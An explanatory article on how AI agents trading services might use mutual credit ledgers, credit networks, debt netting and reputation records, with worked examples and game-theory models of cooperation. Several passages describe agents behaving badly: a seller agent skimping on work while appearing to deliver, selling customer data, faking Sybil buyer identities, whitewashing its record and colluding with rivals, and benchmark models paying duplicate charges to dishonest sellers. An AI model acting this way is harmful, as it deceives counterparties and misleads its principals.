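# Mutual obligation ledgers and reputation systems for cooperation among autonomous AI agents

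## Why agents that trade services keep records

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe it as repeating three steps: plan, act and observe what happened. Agents with different principals have begun to buy services from one another, such as fresh data or help from a stronger model. These trades raise the old problem of trust between strangers, which people have mostly handled with banks, courts, card networks and marketplaces. A mutual obligation ledger is a shared record of what agents owe one another. A reputation system is a shared record of how they have behaved. Researchers and companies have proposed both as ways for agents to cooperate when there is no institution they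 all trust to mediate.

### One trade between strangers

Suppose a bicycle-hire company uses an agent to forecast demand. The agent has 40,000 rows of trip records, with dates in mixed formats, duplicate rows and missing station names, and it needs a clean file by evening. An agent it has never dealt with, working for an unknown principal, offers to clean the data for $4. The clean file is worth $10 to the company, and the cleaning costs the seller $1.50 in computing. If both sides keep the agreement, the company gains $6 and the seller gains $2.50.

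If the company pays in advance, the seller can keep the $4 and do nothing, which earns it $1.50 more than doing the work. If the seller works first, the company can take the file and keep its $4. Each side can work this out before the trade begins. So if they don't expect to meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, neither has much reason to go first, and a trade worth $8.50 to them together doesn't happen. Splitting the job into slices helps a little, because at ten cents per 1,000 rows, neither side risks more than ten cents at a time. But many jobs are hard to split. Removing duplicates is one of them, since the two copies of a row may be in different slices.

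Besides stealing outright, the seller might delete every row that lacks a station name, which takes much less work than looking the names up. The file would still load without an error, but it would distort the forecast for the stations with the worst records, and the company might not notice for weeks, if ever. The seller could also copy and sell any customer details in the trip records, which a refund would not undo. The seller is at risk too, since the buyer may complain falsely about careful work or insist that the order was for twice as many rows.

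An agent that keeps records of its purchases can avoid some losses, such as paying twice for the same thing. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models a wallet and 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Sellers asked 108 times for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, and the agent paid again 52 times. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. The sums were tiny, each model had one run per task, and the authors work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran. They recommend that an agent check its receipts and the listed price before it pays. A shared record might also help protect an agent from sellers who have cheated only others, which its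 private record would not show.

The trade also has four parties, two agents and two principals, and any of them can cause trouble. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone delegates a task to another whose motives differ from their own. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) think that most present-day agents have no hidden agenda against their own users, though they may still pursue a badly specified goal. They expect this to change in an economy where agents act for many owners with unknown aims. The bicycle company has to consider whether the other agent will do what its principal wants and whether that principal wants to deal honestly.

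### Five jobs of an intermediary

People seldom make such a trade without protection. A person who wanted the same file cleaned would probably use an online freelance marketplace as a trusted intermediary, meaning a third party on whose honesty the trade depends. The marketplace combines five services that can be provided separately.

A third party stores the offer, the price, the deadline and the delivered file on its own computers, where neither side of the trade can alter them afterwards.

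A marketplace can use a bank account or company registration to connect a username to someone it can find again and refuse a second account. Most agents lack such a link. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that even private bodies such as credit rating agencies depend on the law to establish and register identities. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes filling this gap with "identity binding", a process that authenticates a legal person and links that person to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public.

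It judges delivery when the two sides disagree, which is harder for some tasks than for others. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a machine can check, with open-ended research, where the client needs either a worker it already trusts or expensive oversight. Data cleaning falls between the two. A short program can count duplicate rows and malformed dates, but only someone who knows the city can tell whether the station names are right.

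It enforces payment, by holding the buyer's $4 before work begins or by charging a card, with the courts some distance behind.

An intermediary also bears losses. Even if it does its other four jobs perfectly, an honest party can still lose money, for instance when a seller spends the buyer's payment and goes bankrupt. Somebody then has to refund the buyer from their own funds.

Of these jobs, the one a shared record can most obviously take over for agents is record-keeping. It can help with enforcement only indirectly. It cannot collect a debt, but it removes one of the conditions that made the $4 trade fail, which was that nobody else would hear what happened. If future partners read the record and refuse to deal with a defaulter, an agent that defaults now loses later business. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much future business there is, who reads the record, and whether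 the defaulter can simply come back under another name. Judging delivery and bearing losses look much harder to hand over, since a record cannot inspect a file or cover a loss.

### The case for doing without one

Cost is one reason not to have agents use the marketplaces that people use. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted 138 million automated payments made through the x402 protocol on one network, and that more than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. A card fee on such a payment can exceed the price of the service, and no marketplace will pay a person to investigate a ten-cent dispute. Elaborate substitutes can also be too expensive for such small trades. Tomašev and colleagues note in their work on delegation that below a certain size and risk, negotiating, contracting and checking cost more than the task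 is worth, so an agent does better to skip them.

The other reason concerns power. *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out the thinking behind a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It observes that if two people's agents want to transact today, they will probably use a shared platform that controls identity, rules and fees, and that such platforms can see more as they grow. ARIA wants agents to be able to make secure contracts with one another "without intermediaries". It expects this to allow bargains that are now too small to be worth the trouble. In one example, a delivery vehicle's agent might pay residents' agents £0.02 for the fumes it brings into their street. ARIA has put nearly £50 million into the programme and plans to open an "Arena" in early 2027, where agents will run small businesses that sell real goods while rival teams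 earn rewards for finding their weaknesses.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, make a broader argument in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect agents to form their own economic layer whether or not anyone plans it, and ask what rules it should have. They imagine a robot that pays another robot nearby to do a task, while a third agent sells the second robot information on whether the price is fair. Where one agent answers a user with the help of several others, payment and reputation could pass back along the chain to each contributor in proportion to its usefulness. They think reputation matters because it can make staying in good standing worth more than cheating once. They also warn that a failure among fast-moving agents might spill into the human economy, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely blamed on automated trading.

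These proposals differ on how much authority can be removed. ARIA puts its hopes in cryptography and secure hardware. *Virtual Agent Economies* gives a large role to regulators, who could revoke the credentials of misbehaving agents and might even outlaw trade with unregistered ones. Hadfield and Koh argue that markets work well only with many legal rules in place. In the bicycle company's case, the argument for regulators and legal rules seems stronger. Cryptography can establish who signed a file and when, but not whether the station names in it are correct or who pays if they are wrong.

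Trade between agents is growing fast from a low base. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, quotes the head of product at Mastercard, which sells tools for such trade, calling the arrival of mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse "a bit of a turning point". Mastercard had launched a service for payments between agents in June, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Typically a developer loads an agent's wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer aims to keep each one worth a dollar, and the agent spends them as it works, for example on up-to-date information or a security check of some code. The payments appear on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules so that no single operator can rewrite it. These payments are weak evidence that services are being traded, because it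 is hard to tell from payment totals whether anyone delivered a service, according to a study described in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups in mid-2026, found that organisations own many agents but rarely connect them deliberately. Most existing trade seems to consist of small purchases paid for immediately. Credit between strangers' agents, where a ledger of debts would matter most, is still largely a proposal.

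### What agents owe and how they have behaved

Suppose the seller cleans the file first and agrees to wait until Friday for its $4. The company now has an obligation, meaning a recorded debt. The ledger entry needs little more than the debtor, the creditor, the amount and the due date. A party can also owe a service. If the company had paid in advance, the seller would owe it a clean file. A ledger of obligations shows what each party owes and is owed at a given moment, so when the company pays, its balance returns to zero.

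A reputation record describes how an agent has behaved over time, and people use it to guess how the agent will behave in future. A balance doesn't show this history. Three agents can all have a balance of zero even though one has never borrowed, another has borrowed 200 times and paid on each due date, and the third failed to pay a debt that its creditor then wrote off. Few lenders would treat these agents alike, because their histories suggest different risks.

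The ledger can feed the reputation record if it preserves how each debt ended. On Friday the $4 entry closes as paid or stays open as overdue, and either outcome is added to the company's history. Other agents can use that history to decide how much credit to extend, which determines the next entries in the ledger. The history is useful because it is based on events with a date and an amount, while a star rating may reflect only the rater's mood. But it covers only part of what a partner wants to know. Prompt payment shows that the company is a good debtor, but it doesn't show whether the seller cleans data well. Even when the ledger records an obligation to deliver a clean file, someone has to decide whether the delivered file meets it.

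An agent's record also depends on whether it counts debts by number or by value. An agent that repays 100 debts of five cents and then defaults on one of $400 has honoured 99% of its debts by number but only a little over 1% by value. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar concern about a permanent ledger of completed tasks that would record each task's outcome, the resources used, whether the agent met its deadline, and the client's verdict on quality. An agent could build a good record there by accepting only easy, low-risk work. They distinguish reputation, which is public, from trust, which is each client's private threshold for a particular job. The bicycle company might let a seller with ten good reviews handle its trip records but require far more reviews before letting one handle its payroll.

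One company could keep the record, but that brings back an intermediary for at least that job. A blockchain spreads the job over many operators. It can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed steps automatically, such as releasing the seller's $4 when a stated condition is met. A smart contract can check whether a payment arrived on the same blockchain, but it can't check on its own whether a file stored elsewhere is clean. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering agents, stores clients' feedback and leaves readers to work out a score themselves.

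Protecting entries from later alteration does not make them true. The data-cleaning seller could set up thirty buyer agents and have each of them praise its work. These are Sybil identities, many names that a single party secretly runs. The seller could also cheat the bicycle company, abandon its name and return the next morning with a blank history, which is called whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) attributes this problem to agents' loose connection to any accountable person. If a new identity is easy enough to obtain, the loss of a reputation need not last, and reputation alone may fail to keep agents honest. The seller could also collude with a separately owned rival by agreeing that each will vouch for the other. Basing reputation on debts instead of ratings does not stop these tricks. Thirty invented buyers can repeatedly borrow from the seller and repay it with the seller's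 own money. Their repayments will look like anyone else's unless a reader counts only the creditors it has some independent reason to believe.

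## How a ledger of mutual obligations works

The data cleaner can't do much with the bicycle company's $4 debt before Friday. A shared ledger can let the cleaner spend what it is owed elsewhere, and let the company work off the debt by selling to somebody else. The two main designs are mutual credit systems, in which members owe the membership as a whole, and credit networks, in which every debt stays between two agents that have agreed to deal with each other.

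### Debts to the whole membership

Suppose the company's agent, the cleaner and an agent that sells maps all join a mutual credit system that keeps balances in dollars. Everyone starts at zero. When the company accepts the clean file, the ledger's operator subtracts $4 from the company's balance and adds $4 to the cleaner's. Nobody needed any money beforehand. *Hypersyn* (Ramabaja, 2022), a draft design for mutual credit without an operator, describes the money as "created on the spot" by the matching entries. Next, the cleaner buys a map for $3, and the map seller buys a demand forecast from the company for $3.

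| After | Company | Cleaner | Map seller | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The clean file | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| The map | −4 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| The forecast | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The company has worked off $3 of its debt without paying the cleaner anything. The balances sum to zero at every step because each entry subtracts from one member's balance exactly what it adds to another's. This makes arithmetic errors easy to spot, but it doesn't expose invented sales, because they also keep the total at zero.

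A credit limit stops members from buying forever without selling. If the company's limit is 10, the operator refuses any purchase that would take its balance below −10, so the company can now spend another 9. Some systems also cap positive balances, because one member can be in credit only while others are in debt. Networks of human businesses such as WIR in Switzerland and Sardex in Sardinia keep central ledgers of this kind.

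If the company quits while its balance is −1, the cleaner still has +1, but no remaining member has a matching debt to work off. The loss falls on the members as a group, so no one can avoid it by refusing to deal with the company. Everyone therefore depends on whoever sets the limits, which makes the operator an intermediary even if it never handles money. Ramabaja thinks mutual credit historically worked only in small communities. In a larger group, more trades happen between people who won't meet again, so members have less reason to trust one another's debts.

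### Limits set partner by partner

In a credit network, each lender sets its own credit limits. Three groups of researchers proposed the model separately in the 2000s, and Dandekar, Goel and colleagues worked out much of its mathematics in *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (2010). They define it as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them, where each point is an agent. An arrow from agent u to agent v has a capacity, c(u,v), which is how much more of v's debt u is willing to accept.

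For v to pay u an amount p, c(u,v) must be at least p. To pay, v gives u an IOU, a promise to pay later. The payment lowers c(u,v) by p and raises c(v,u) by p, because v will always take back its own IOUs. The total capacity of the link, c(u,v) + c(v,u), stays the same.

Now suppose the cleaner has never dealt with the bicycle company, but both know the map seller. The cleaner will accept up to $10 of the map seller's debt, and the map seller will accept up to $6 of the company's. To pay for the $4 file, the company gives the map seller an IOU for $4, and the map seller gives the cleaner an IOU for $4. The cleaner will now accept only $6 more from the map seller, and the map seller only $2 more from the company. In the opposite direction, the company will now accept up to $4 from the map seller, and the map seller up to $4 from the cleaner. If the file had cost $7, the payment would have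 failed at the link between the map seller and the company. In a bigger network, a payment can be split across several chains. The largest possible payment is the maximum flow from payee to payer, which standard algorithms find quickly.

If the company disappears after receiving its file, the map seller holds a worthless IOU for 4 and still owes the cleaner 4. The cleaner loses nothing as long as the map seller pays. If the company had used all its credit first, the map seller would have lost 6, the limit it chose. An agent can lose no more than the sum of the limits it has granted to partners that default, unless it forgives them and lends again. Dandekar and colleagues point out that this also limits the damage fake agents can do. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for AI markets, likewise authorises payments according to the capacity of a trust network.

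The map seller's reason for taking part is less clear. It earned nothing from the trade and took on the risk that the company would default. Dandekar and colleagues treat limits as given and assume that agents in the middle pass payments along. They list the incentive to do so as an open problem and note that their mathematical approach would no longer work if agents charged fees for it. A real network would probably need either fees or a habit of returning favours.

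### How often payments get through

A limit that protects a lender will also block some honest payments. Dandekar and colleagues studied what share of payments would fail in the long run. In their network, one randomly chosen agent at a time tries to pay one unit to another. Every link has the same total capacity, c, and any two agents try to pay each other equally often.

They first showed that the choice of chain doesn't affect whether later payments succeed. If a payment could go from the company to the cleaner through either of two agents, the two outcomes differ only by some debt moved around a loop, which leaves each agent's total remaining credit unchanged. They then proved that, in the long run, every reachable division of credit among the agents is equally likely, so they could find the failure rate by counting the divisions that block a given payment.

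How often payments fail depends heavily on the network's shape. In a network with no loops, a payment that must cross l links succeeds with probability (c/(c+1))^l. If c is 10, that is 91% across one link, 83% across two and 39% across ten. In a line of agents, most pairs are far apart, so nearly all payments fail once the line is long enough. A ring has the same problem. In a star, where everyone has a link to one hub, no payment crosses more than two links, and the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/c, however many agents join. If all n agents have links to one another, the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/(nc), so payments become more reliable as the network grows.

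Real networks are more irregular than this. For random networks, Dandekar and colleagues offer conjectures supported by simulations. With 200 agents, a capacity of one unit per link and an average of 25 partners each, more than 90% of payments succeeded. With ten partners each, the rate was between 75% and 78% and hardly changed as the network grew from 20 agents to 500. Having more partners or larger limits raised the success rate.

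A central ledger does only slightly better than a decentralised one when the network is well connected. If a central bank grants n agents total credit of C, the failure rate is (n−1)/(C+n−1). For 100 agents with ten partners each and one unit of credit per link, C is about 500, so a central ledger with the same total credit would complete about 83% of payments. Decentralising therefore lowers the completion rate by five to eight percentage points in this network, but in a large ring it would prevent nearly all the payments that a central ledger could complete.

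These figures are probably too optimistic for a market of AI agents, because they assume that trade flows equally in both directions. The bicycle company's agent mostly buys. If its only link is with the map seller, and it makes one-dollar purchases without selling anything, its credit of 6 runs out after six purchases. Every later payment fails until the agent settles its debt in money. Many agents would also be paying the same few suppliers of data and models, and those suppliers would have little reason to buy much from them. Dandekar and colleagues leave uneven patterns of trade for later research.

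Another problem is that lenders can't see one another's limits. An agent with 50 partners that each allow it $10 can run up debts of $500, even if none of them would have trusted it with that much. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières, 2020) therefore adds a cap on each agent's total borrowing, and proves that the choice of chain still doesn't matter and that all permitted divisions of credit remain equally likely.

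They also found that tight caps make the shape of the network irrelevant. How tight they must be depends on the network's edge expansion, h. Every group containing at most half of the agents has a ratio of the total capacity of the links leaving it to the number of agents in it, and h is the lowest of these ratios. If the caps keep each agent's balance within a range no wider than h, centred on the middle of what its links allow, the network behaves exactly like a star, and whether a payment succeeds depends only on the balances of the payer and payee. If every range is h wide, the success rate for any pair is between 1 − 2/h and 1 − 1/(h+1), or between 90% and about 95% when h is 20.

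A dense credit network with caps on total debt works much like a central mutual credit ledger with a limit for each member. Unlike a pure credit network, it needs a person or program that can see each agent's total borrowing. Ramseyer and colleagues suggest a smart contract that all members share. They have in mind Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, where a link's capacity comes from money the partners lock up rather than from trust. With a cap on total borrowing, an agent could lock up one sum to cover all its links instead of a separate sum for each.

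Extra credit between two agents in a capped network can make payments between other agents less likely to succeed. Ramseyer and colleagues describe a hub with four outer agents and one unit of capacity per link, where the agents hold two units of credit in total. A third of payments between any two outer agents succeed. If two of them open a direct link, the success rate for payments between the other two falls, approaching a quarter as the new link's capacity grows.

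### Cancelling debts around a loop

A network that runs short of credit can free some of it by netting, which means cancelling debts that offset one another. Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 6. If they all paid in full, 6 would go around the loop and return to where it started, so they can take 6 off each debt instead. A then owes B 4, B owes C 4 and C owes A nothing. The total debt drops from 26 to 8 and no money moves. Overall, A still owes 4, B is still even and C is still owed 4.

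The parties have to make these changes together. If A forgave C's debt of 6 while B went on demanding the full 10, A would be worse off. To avoid this, *Cycles Protocol* (Buchman, Dini and colleagues, 2024) uses a blockchain to apply either all the changes in a loop at once or none of them.

B is now only passing a debt along. If C accepts A as its debtor, B can drop out, leaving a single debt of 4 from A to C. Buchman and colleagues treat C's consent as a type of loan to A, and it deserves the same care as any other loan. C had judged B to be a good debtor, but may know nothing about A. After the change, C bears the loss if A defaults, whereas before it B would still have owed C the 4. Cancelling a loop requires no such judgement, because everyone keeps the same partners and has smaller debts.

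A loop among three agents is easy to see, but among thousands of agents there can be too many possible loops to list, and the order in which a program cancels them affects how much debt it clears. Suppose A's debt to B belongs to both a loop of three debts and a loop of five, and every debt is 10. Cancelling either loop removes the shared debt, which breaks the other loop. A program that starts with the shorter loop cancels 30 of the 70 in total debt, while one that starts with the longer loop cancels 50.

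Buchman and colleagues avoid searching for loops. Their program first works out how much each party is short or ahead overall. It then finds how to send money from those that are short to those that are ahead along existing debts, using as little debt as possible. The debt used on those routes remains. The rest must lie in loops, so the program cancels it. In the seven-debt example, B is 10 short and A is 10 ahead. The best route from B to A runs through C and uses 20 of debt, which leaves the better total of 50 to cancel. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, and computers can solve large ones. *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that extra rules can make netting much harder.

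How much debt netting can cancel depends on how much of it lies in loops. De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula tested netting on 133,191 Romanian invoices from 2021, worth €19.67 billion. Cancelling loops removed 21% of the debt, though the best possible figure may be somewhat higher because their program picked the shortest loop first. Fewer than a quarter of the 11,725 firms were in any loop, probably because supply chains mostly run one way, from manufacturers to wholesalers to shops. In Italian data on 760,000 companies, Buchman and colleagues found that loops made up nearly 10% of the debt. Adding a little money could clear much more, since a single payment can settle a whole chain of debts.

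The Romanian study also tried a method that needs no loops. Whenever A owes B and B owes C, the program subtracts the smaller debt from both and has A owe that amount to C. This removed 54% of the debt, even counting A's new debts to C, and did better than loop-cancelling in every month of the year. It needs only B and its direct partners to cooperate, whereas a search for loops normally requires someone to see all the debts. De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula call it "agentifiable" for this reason, meaning that each firm could run it itself. But many creditors would be waiting for payment from firms they had never chosen to trust.

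*TradeMech* (2026) describes the same trade-off in financial markets, where existing methods that cancel more debt also do more to change who bears the risk of whose default. To avoid this, it proposes keeping the original contracts in reserve and restoring them for any party that fails to commit its goods in advance. That works better in a bond market than among agents that buy on credit, since those agents can't commit the money yet. Finance more often uses a clearing house. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) explains that the clearing house replaces debts between members with debts to and from itself, and takes deposits from members in case one defaults. This makes netting simple but brings back a trusted intermediary that bears losses.

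Trade between agents might contain even fewer loops than trade in Romania. The cleaner spent $1.50 on computing to earn its $4, and the company that sold the computing doesn't need a stranger's agent to clean its data. If most money ends up with a few large suppliers of models and computing, cancelling loops won't save much.

### Who keeps the record

An agent with 6 left on a credit line could promise the same 6 to two sellers at once. Every working system must prevent or punish this double spending, and the method it uses largely determines who stores the record and who can read it.

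Ryan Fugger launched the website Ripplepay, an early credit network, in 2004. A company later took the name Ripple for a different ledger with its own currency, XRP. Trustlines rebuilt Fugger's idea as smart contracts on a blockchain. Circles, which launched in 2020, gives each member a steady supply of a personal currency and lets members choose whose currency to accept. Payments pass through chains of members linked by these choices, as in a credit network. But issuers don't have to repay anything, so Circles is closer to a basic income than to lending.

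| System | Who stores the record | What deals with double spending | Who can see balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripplepay | The website's operator | The operator's database | The two partners and the operator |
| Trustlines | The computers that run a blockchain | A smart contract checks each limit | Anyone |
| Circles | The computers that run a blockchain | A smart contract checks who accepts whose currency | Anyone |
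| Hypersyn | Each member, with partial copies held by its partners | Partners compare signed records and cut off offenders | Partners, in part |
| Cycles | The computers that run a blockchain, in encrypted form | The blockchain applies a whole batch or nothing | Each party sees its own debts |

Hypersyn is the most decentralised of these designs. Each member keeps its own entries and signs a counter that goes up whenever they change, along with a short code computed from all the entries, so that changing any entry changes the code. If a member shows different versions of an entry to different partners, the partners can prove it by comparing signatures. They then cut their links to both agents on the disputed link. This punishes double spending but doesn't prevent it, so a cheat that already plans to leave has little to lose. An honest agent might also lose its partners because of the agent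 at the other end of the link. Ramabaja says the network could process millions of transactions per second, but the draft reports no measurements.

A list of debts reveals a business's customers and suppliers, and Buchman and colleagues think fear of exposing this is one reason small firms have stayed out of clearing systems. In their design, members encrypt their debts before posting them. A sealed area of a computer chip decrypts the debts, works out what to cancel and sends each party only its own results. It also produces a mathematical proof that the changes balance and don't exceed the original debts. The proof would expose a false result even if someone broke into the chip, but it couldn't stop the intruder from reading everyone's debts. In the first version, the proof also doesn't show that the program cancelled as much debt as possible.

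A correct record also depends on who can create a debt. Cycles requires the debtor's signature, so a seller can't invent a customer's debt, but two agents under the same control can still sign debts to each other.

### When the members are software

None of these designs requires its members to be people, and some of the work suits software better. Few people would want to approve an IOU every time two strangers traded through them, but an agent could do it thousands of times a day under rules its principal sets.

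The strongest reason for agents to use credit is that many of their payments are too small to justify a transaction fee. If one agent buys from another 10,000 times a day at a tenth of a cent each time, the two can keep a single running balance and settle $10 at the end of the day. The seller risks losing at most one day's trade, and could reduce that risk by settling every hour. Two agents that trade this often hardly need a network, though. Netting across many agents is more useful when each pair trades only occasionally.

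Software can also change its limits every second. The map seller might cut the company's limit from 6 to 2 as soon as the company misses a payment elsewhere. This prevents new lending but doesn't recover the old debt. It also makes chains unreliable, because a link that had room when an agent planned a payment may have none when the payment arrives. Large-scale netting is slower. Cycles collects debts over a day, a week or a month, and nobody can withdraw one after the calculation has begun. Speed also helps dishonest borrowers, since an agent with 50 credit lines could use them all within a second, before any lender heard about the others. This is a good argument for the caps on total borrowing that Ramseyer and colleagues studied, provided the system can check them before each payment goes through.

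Finding a common unit is harder. Dollars are the obvious choice for agents that sell at posted prices. But some agents may want to swap services directly, such as an hour of spare computing for a clean file, and would have to agree on what each is worth. Dandekar and colleagues simplify by setting every exchange rate to one. They note that if agents issue their own units, the rates around any loop must multiply to one. For example, if a cleaning credit buys two map credits and a map credit buys three forecast credits, a forecast credit must buy one-sixth of a cleaning credit. Otherwise, an agent could profit by trading in a circle.

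Hypersyn lets these rates move. Each pair of partners keeps two reserves, one of each partner's credit, and every purchase must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. In Ramabaja's example, the reserves are 80 of A's credit and 125 of B's. A service priced at 25 in B's credit costs A 20 of its own, because this brings both reserves to 100, and 100 times 100 equals 80 times 125. If A keeps buying the same service and sells nothing, the second purchase costs it 33, the third 67 and the fourth 200. A fifth is impossible because it would empty the reserve of B's credit, and no finite amount of A's credit could then keep the product unchanged. The rising price acts as a credit limit that tightens gradually. Members that share partners can bring their rates back into line by trading around a triangle, so A's credit recovers if it sells to someone else. The rate reflects how much each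 agent has bought and sold, but not whether a particular file was worth the price.

No deployed agent system seems to use full mutual credit, in which members borrow freely from the membership as a whole and repay through their own sales, though a small or private one could easily go unnoticed. The closest case may be the one ANP2 Network describes in *Verifiable identity is half the story*. When a verifier agent approves a task with a reward of 10 credits, the operator's ledger deducts 10 from the buyer's balance and adds 9 to the seller's and 1 to a treasury, so the entries sum to zero. ANP2 Network says this usually takes less than 800 milliseconds and involves no blockchain fees. It openly accepts that members have to trust the operator to keep the books.

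ANP2's credits, though, start with the operator, which runs an agent whose negative balance equals all the credits in circulation. The credits are therefore more like a company's own tokens than debts that members create by trading. ANP2 Network also says that the ledger has no hard credit limit and that each seller decides whether to work for an agent with a negative balance. Unless the treasury spends the 10% fee it collects, everyone else's combined balance falls by one credit for every ten that buyers spend. ANP2 Network gives no figures for how many agents use the system.

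MoltCredit is closer to a credit network. According to Implexa's *MoltCredit Skill*, an agent can grant another a credit line, such as $500, record what each owes the other and settle the balance in stablecoins. A central service keeps the record. Implexa describes no way to pay through a third agent or cancel a loop of debts, and gives no evidence that anyone uses the service. The instructions let a seller enter a debt and don't mention the buyer approving it. The lack of an approval step would be a serious weakness between strangers. Other products use only the vocabulary of credit. The tokens in ATXP's *IOU Tokens for AI Agents* draw on a prepaid balance, so an agent that spends them never goes into debt.

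## Why an agent would honour a debt to a stranger

If no court or deposit backs a ledger entry showing a debt of $4, a self-interested debtor will pay only if paying leaves it better off in the long run. A simple game-theory model of this choice gives exact conditions under which a record of past conduct is enough to make the debtor pay.

### The donation game

In the donation game, one agent, the donor, decides whether to help another, the recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, which is larger than c. Refusing changes neither payoff. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated version for strangers, in which each agent alternates between the two roles and no pair meets twice. The discount factor, γ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If γ is 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now,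 perhaps because there is a 10% chance that the agent will have stopped trading by then.

An agent that has been paid to clean data but still owes the file is in the donor's position, because its only reward for doing the work is what other agents will do for it later. The model fits a money debt less well, because the creditor gains only what the debtor pays. For a money debt, b is better read as what being trusted next time is worth to the debtor.

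Suppose everyone knows which round is the last. Helping in that round costs c and can't earn anything later, so every donor refuses. Donors in the round before know they will get no help next time whatever they do, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Universal refusal is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies that no agent could gain by abandoning at any point in the game. Even a perfect public record doesn't change this. An agent market with a published closing date would have the same problem.

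If the game has no last round but only the donor and recipient see what happened, universal refusal is again the only equilibrium. The recipient won't meet the donor again, and later partners can't react to something they don't know. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove a similar result for two-sided trades, but mention Michihiro Kandori's finding that under other ways of matching traders, strangers can sometimes stay honest without shared information. For example, everyone who is cheated might start cheating others, until the damage comes back to whoever started it. This system is brittle because one honest mistake can set off the same collapse.

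With a public record, helping can pay. Suppose all agents help as long as nobody has ever refused, and all refuse forever after the first refusal. A donor that follows this rule pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. Its total payoff is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets zero in this round and every later one. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing whenever γ ≥ c/b. If b is 5 and c is 2, the threshold is 0.4. An agent with a γ of 0.9 expects to gain about 13.2 by helping. An agent with a γ of 0.3 would lose about 0.55, so it refuses.

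Many software agents should pass this test easily. An agent that trades hundreds of times a day hardly has to wait for its next trade, so γ mostly reflects the chance that it will still be trading under the same name. That chance may be small if new names are easy to get.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone else refuses, a lone helper loses 2 and gets nothing back, so universal refusal remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) finds the same in groups, where always refusing is stable under any rule for assigning reputations. Members of a new ledger who expect one another to default may therefore all default. There is some evidence that agents can escape this equilibrium. In simulations from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen et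 al., 2026), simple learning programs that all started by refusing could learn to cooperate by trial and error. Experiments have begun to test language models separately.

### Knowing a partner's record

In indirect reciprocity, third parties help an agent because it has helped others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998 and found that it can promote cooperation only if q > c/b, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, c is what the donor gives up by helping, and b is what the recipient gains. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) includes this condition as one of its rules.

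With b = 5 and c = 2, q must exceed 0.4, the same threshold as for γ. But γ measures how much an agent values its future, assuming everyone knows its past, while q measures how often partners know that past and leaves out impatience. A very patient agent might still cheat in a market where few agents look up records, and an agent that is about to leave might cheat even on a fully public ledger.

Geng and colleagues combine the two conditions. Agents in their model help partners with good records, refuse those with bad ones, and treat a partner whose record they can't see as good. Taking the refusal of bad partners as given, this behaviour is stable if and only if γq > c/b. If c/b is 0.4 and γ and q are both 0.6, each exceeds the threshold alone, but their product is 0.36 and cooperation fails.

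Putting records on a public ledger doesn't by itself make q equal to one. A buyer may skip the check to save time or a fee, and a victim may not bother to report a default. The default may also be recorded on a ledger that the next partner doesn't read.

### Judging a refusal

If one default ended all cooperation, a single crashed agent could shut down a market of thousands. It makes more sense for agents to refuse only the defaulter, but then the reputation system must not penalise them for refusing.

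The simplest kind of record, which Nowak and Sigmund called image scoring, marks an agent as good if it helped and bad if it refused. If the bicycle company refuses to help someone, it gets a bad mark. The cleaner then refuses to help the company, as the rule requires, so the cleaner gets a bad mark too, and the next agent it meets may refuse to help it.

The cleaner can avoid this by helping the company. It loses 2 but protects a good name worth 5, just as it would by helping anyone else. But if everyone reasons this way, defaulters lose nothing. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, point out that under image scoring an agent will help good partners and refuse bad ones only if it is indifferent between helping and refusing. Zhu and colleagues' proof for markets that rely on public gossip seems to have a gap here. Its agents refuse anyone reported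 for refusing, and recipients report every refusal, so an agent that punishes a defector is reported too. That agent would gain by helping instead, and the proof doesn't check this case.

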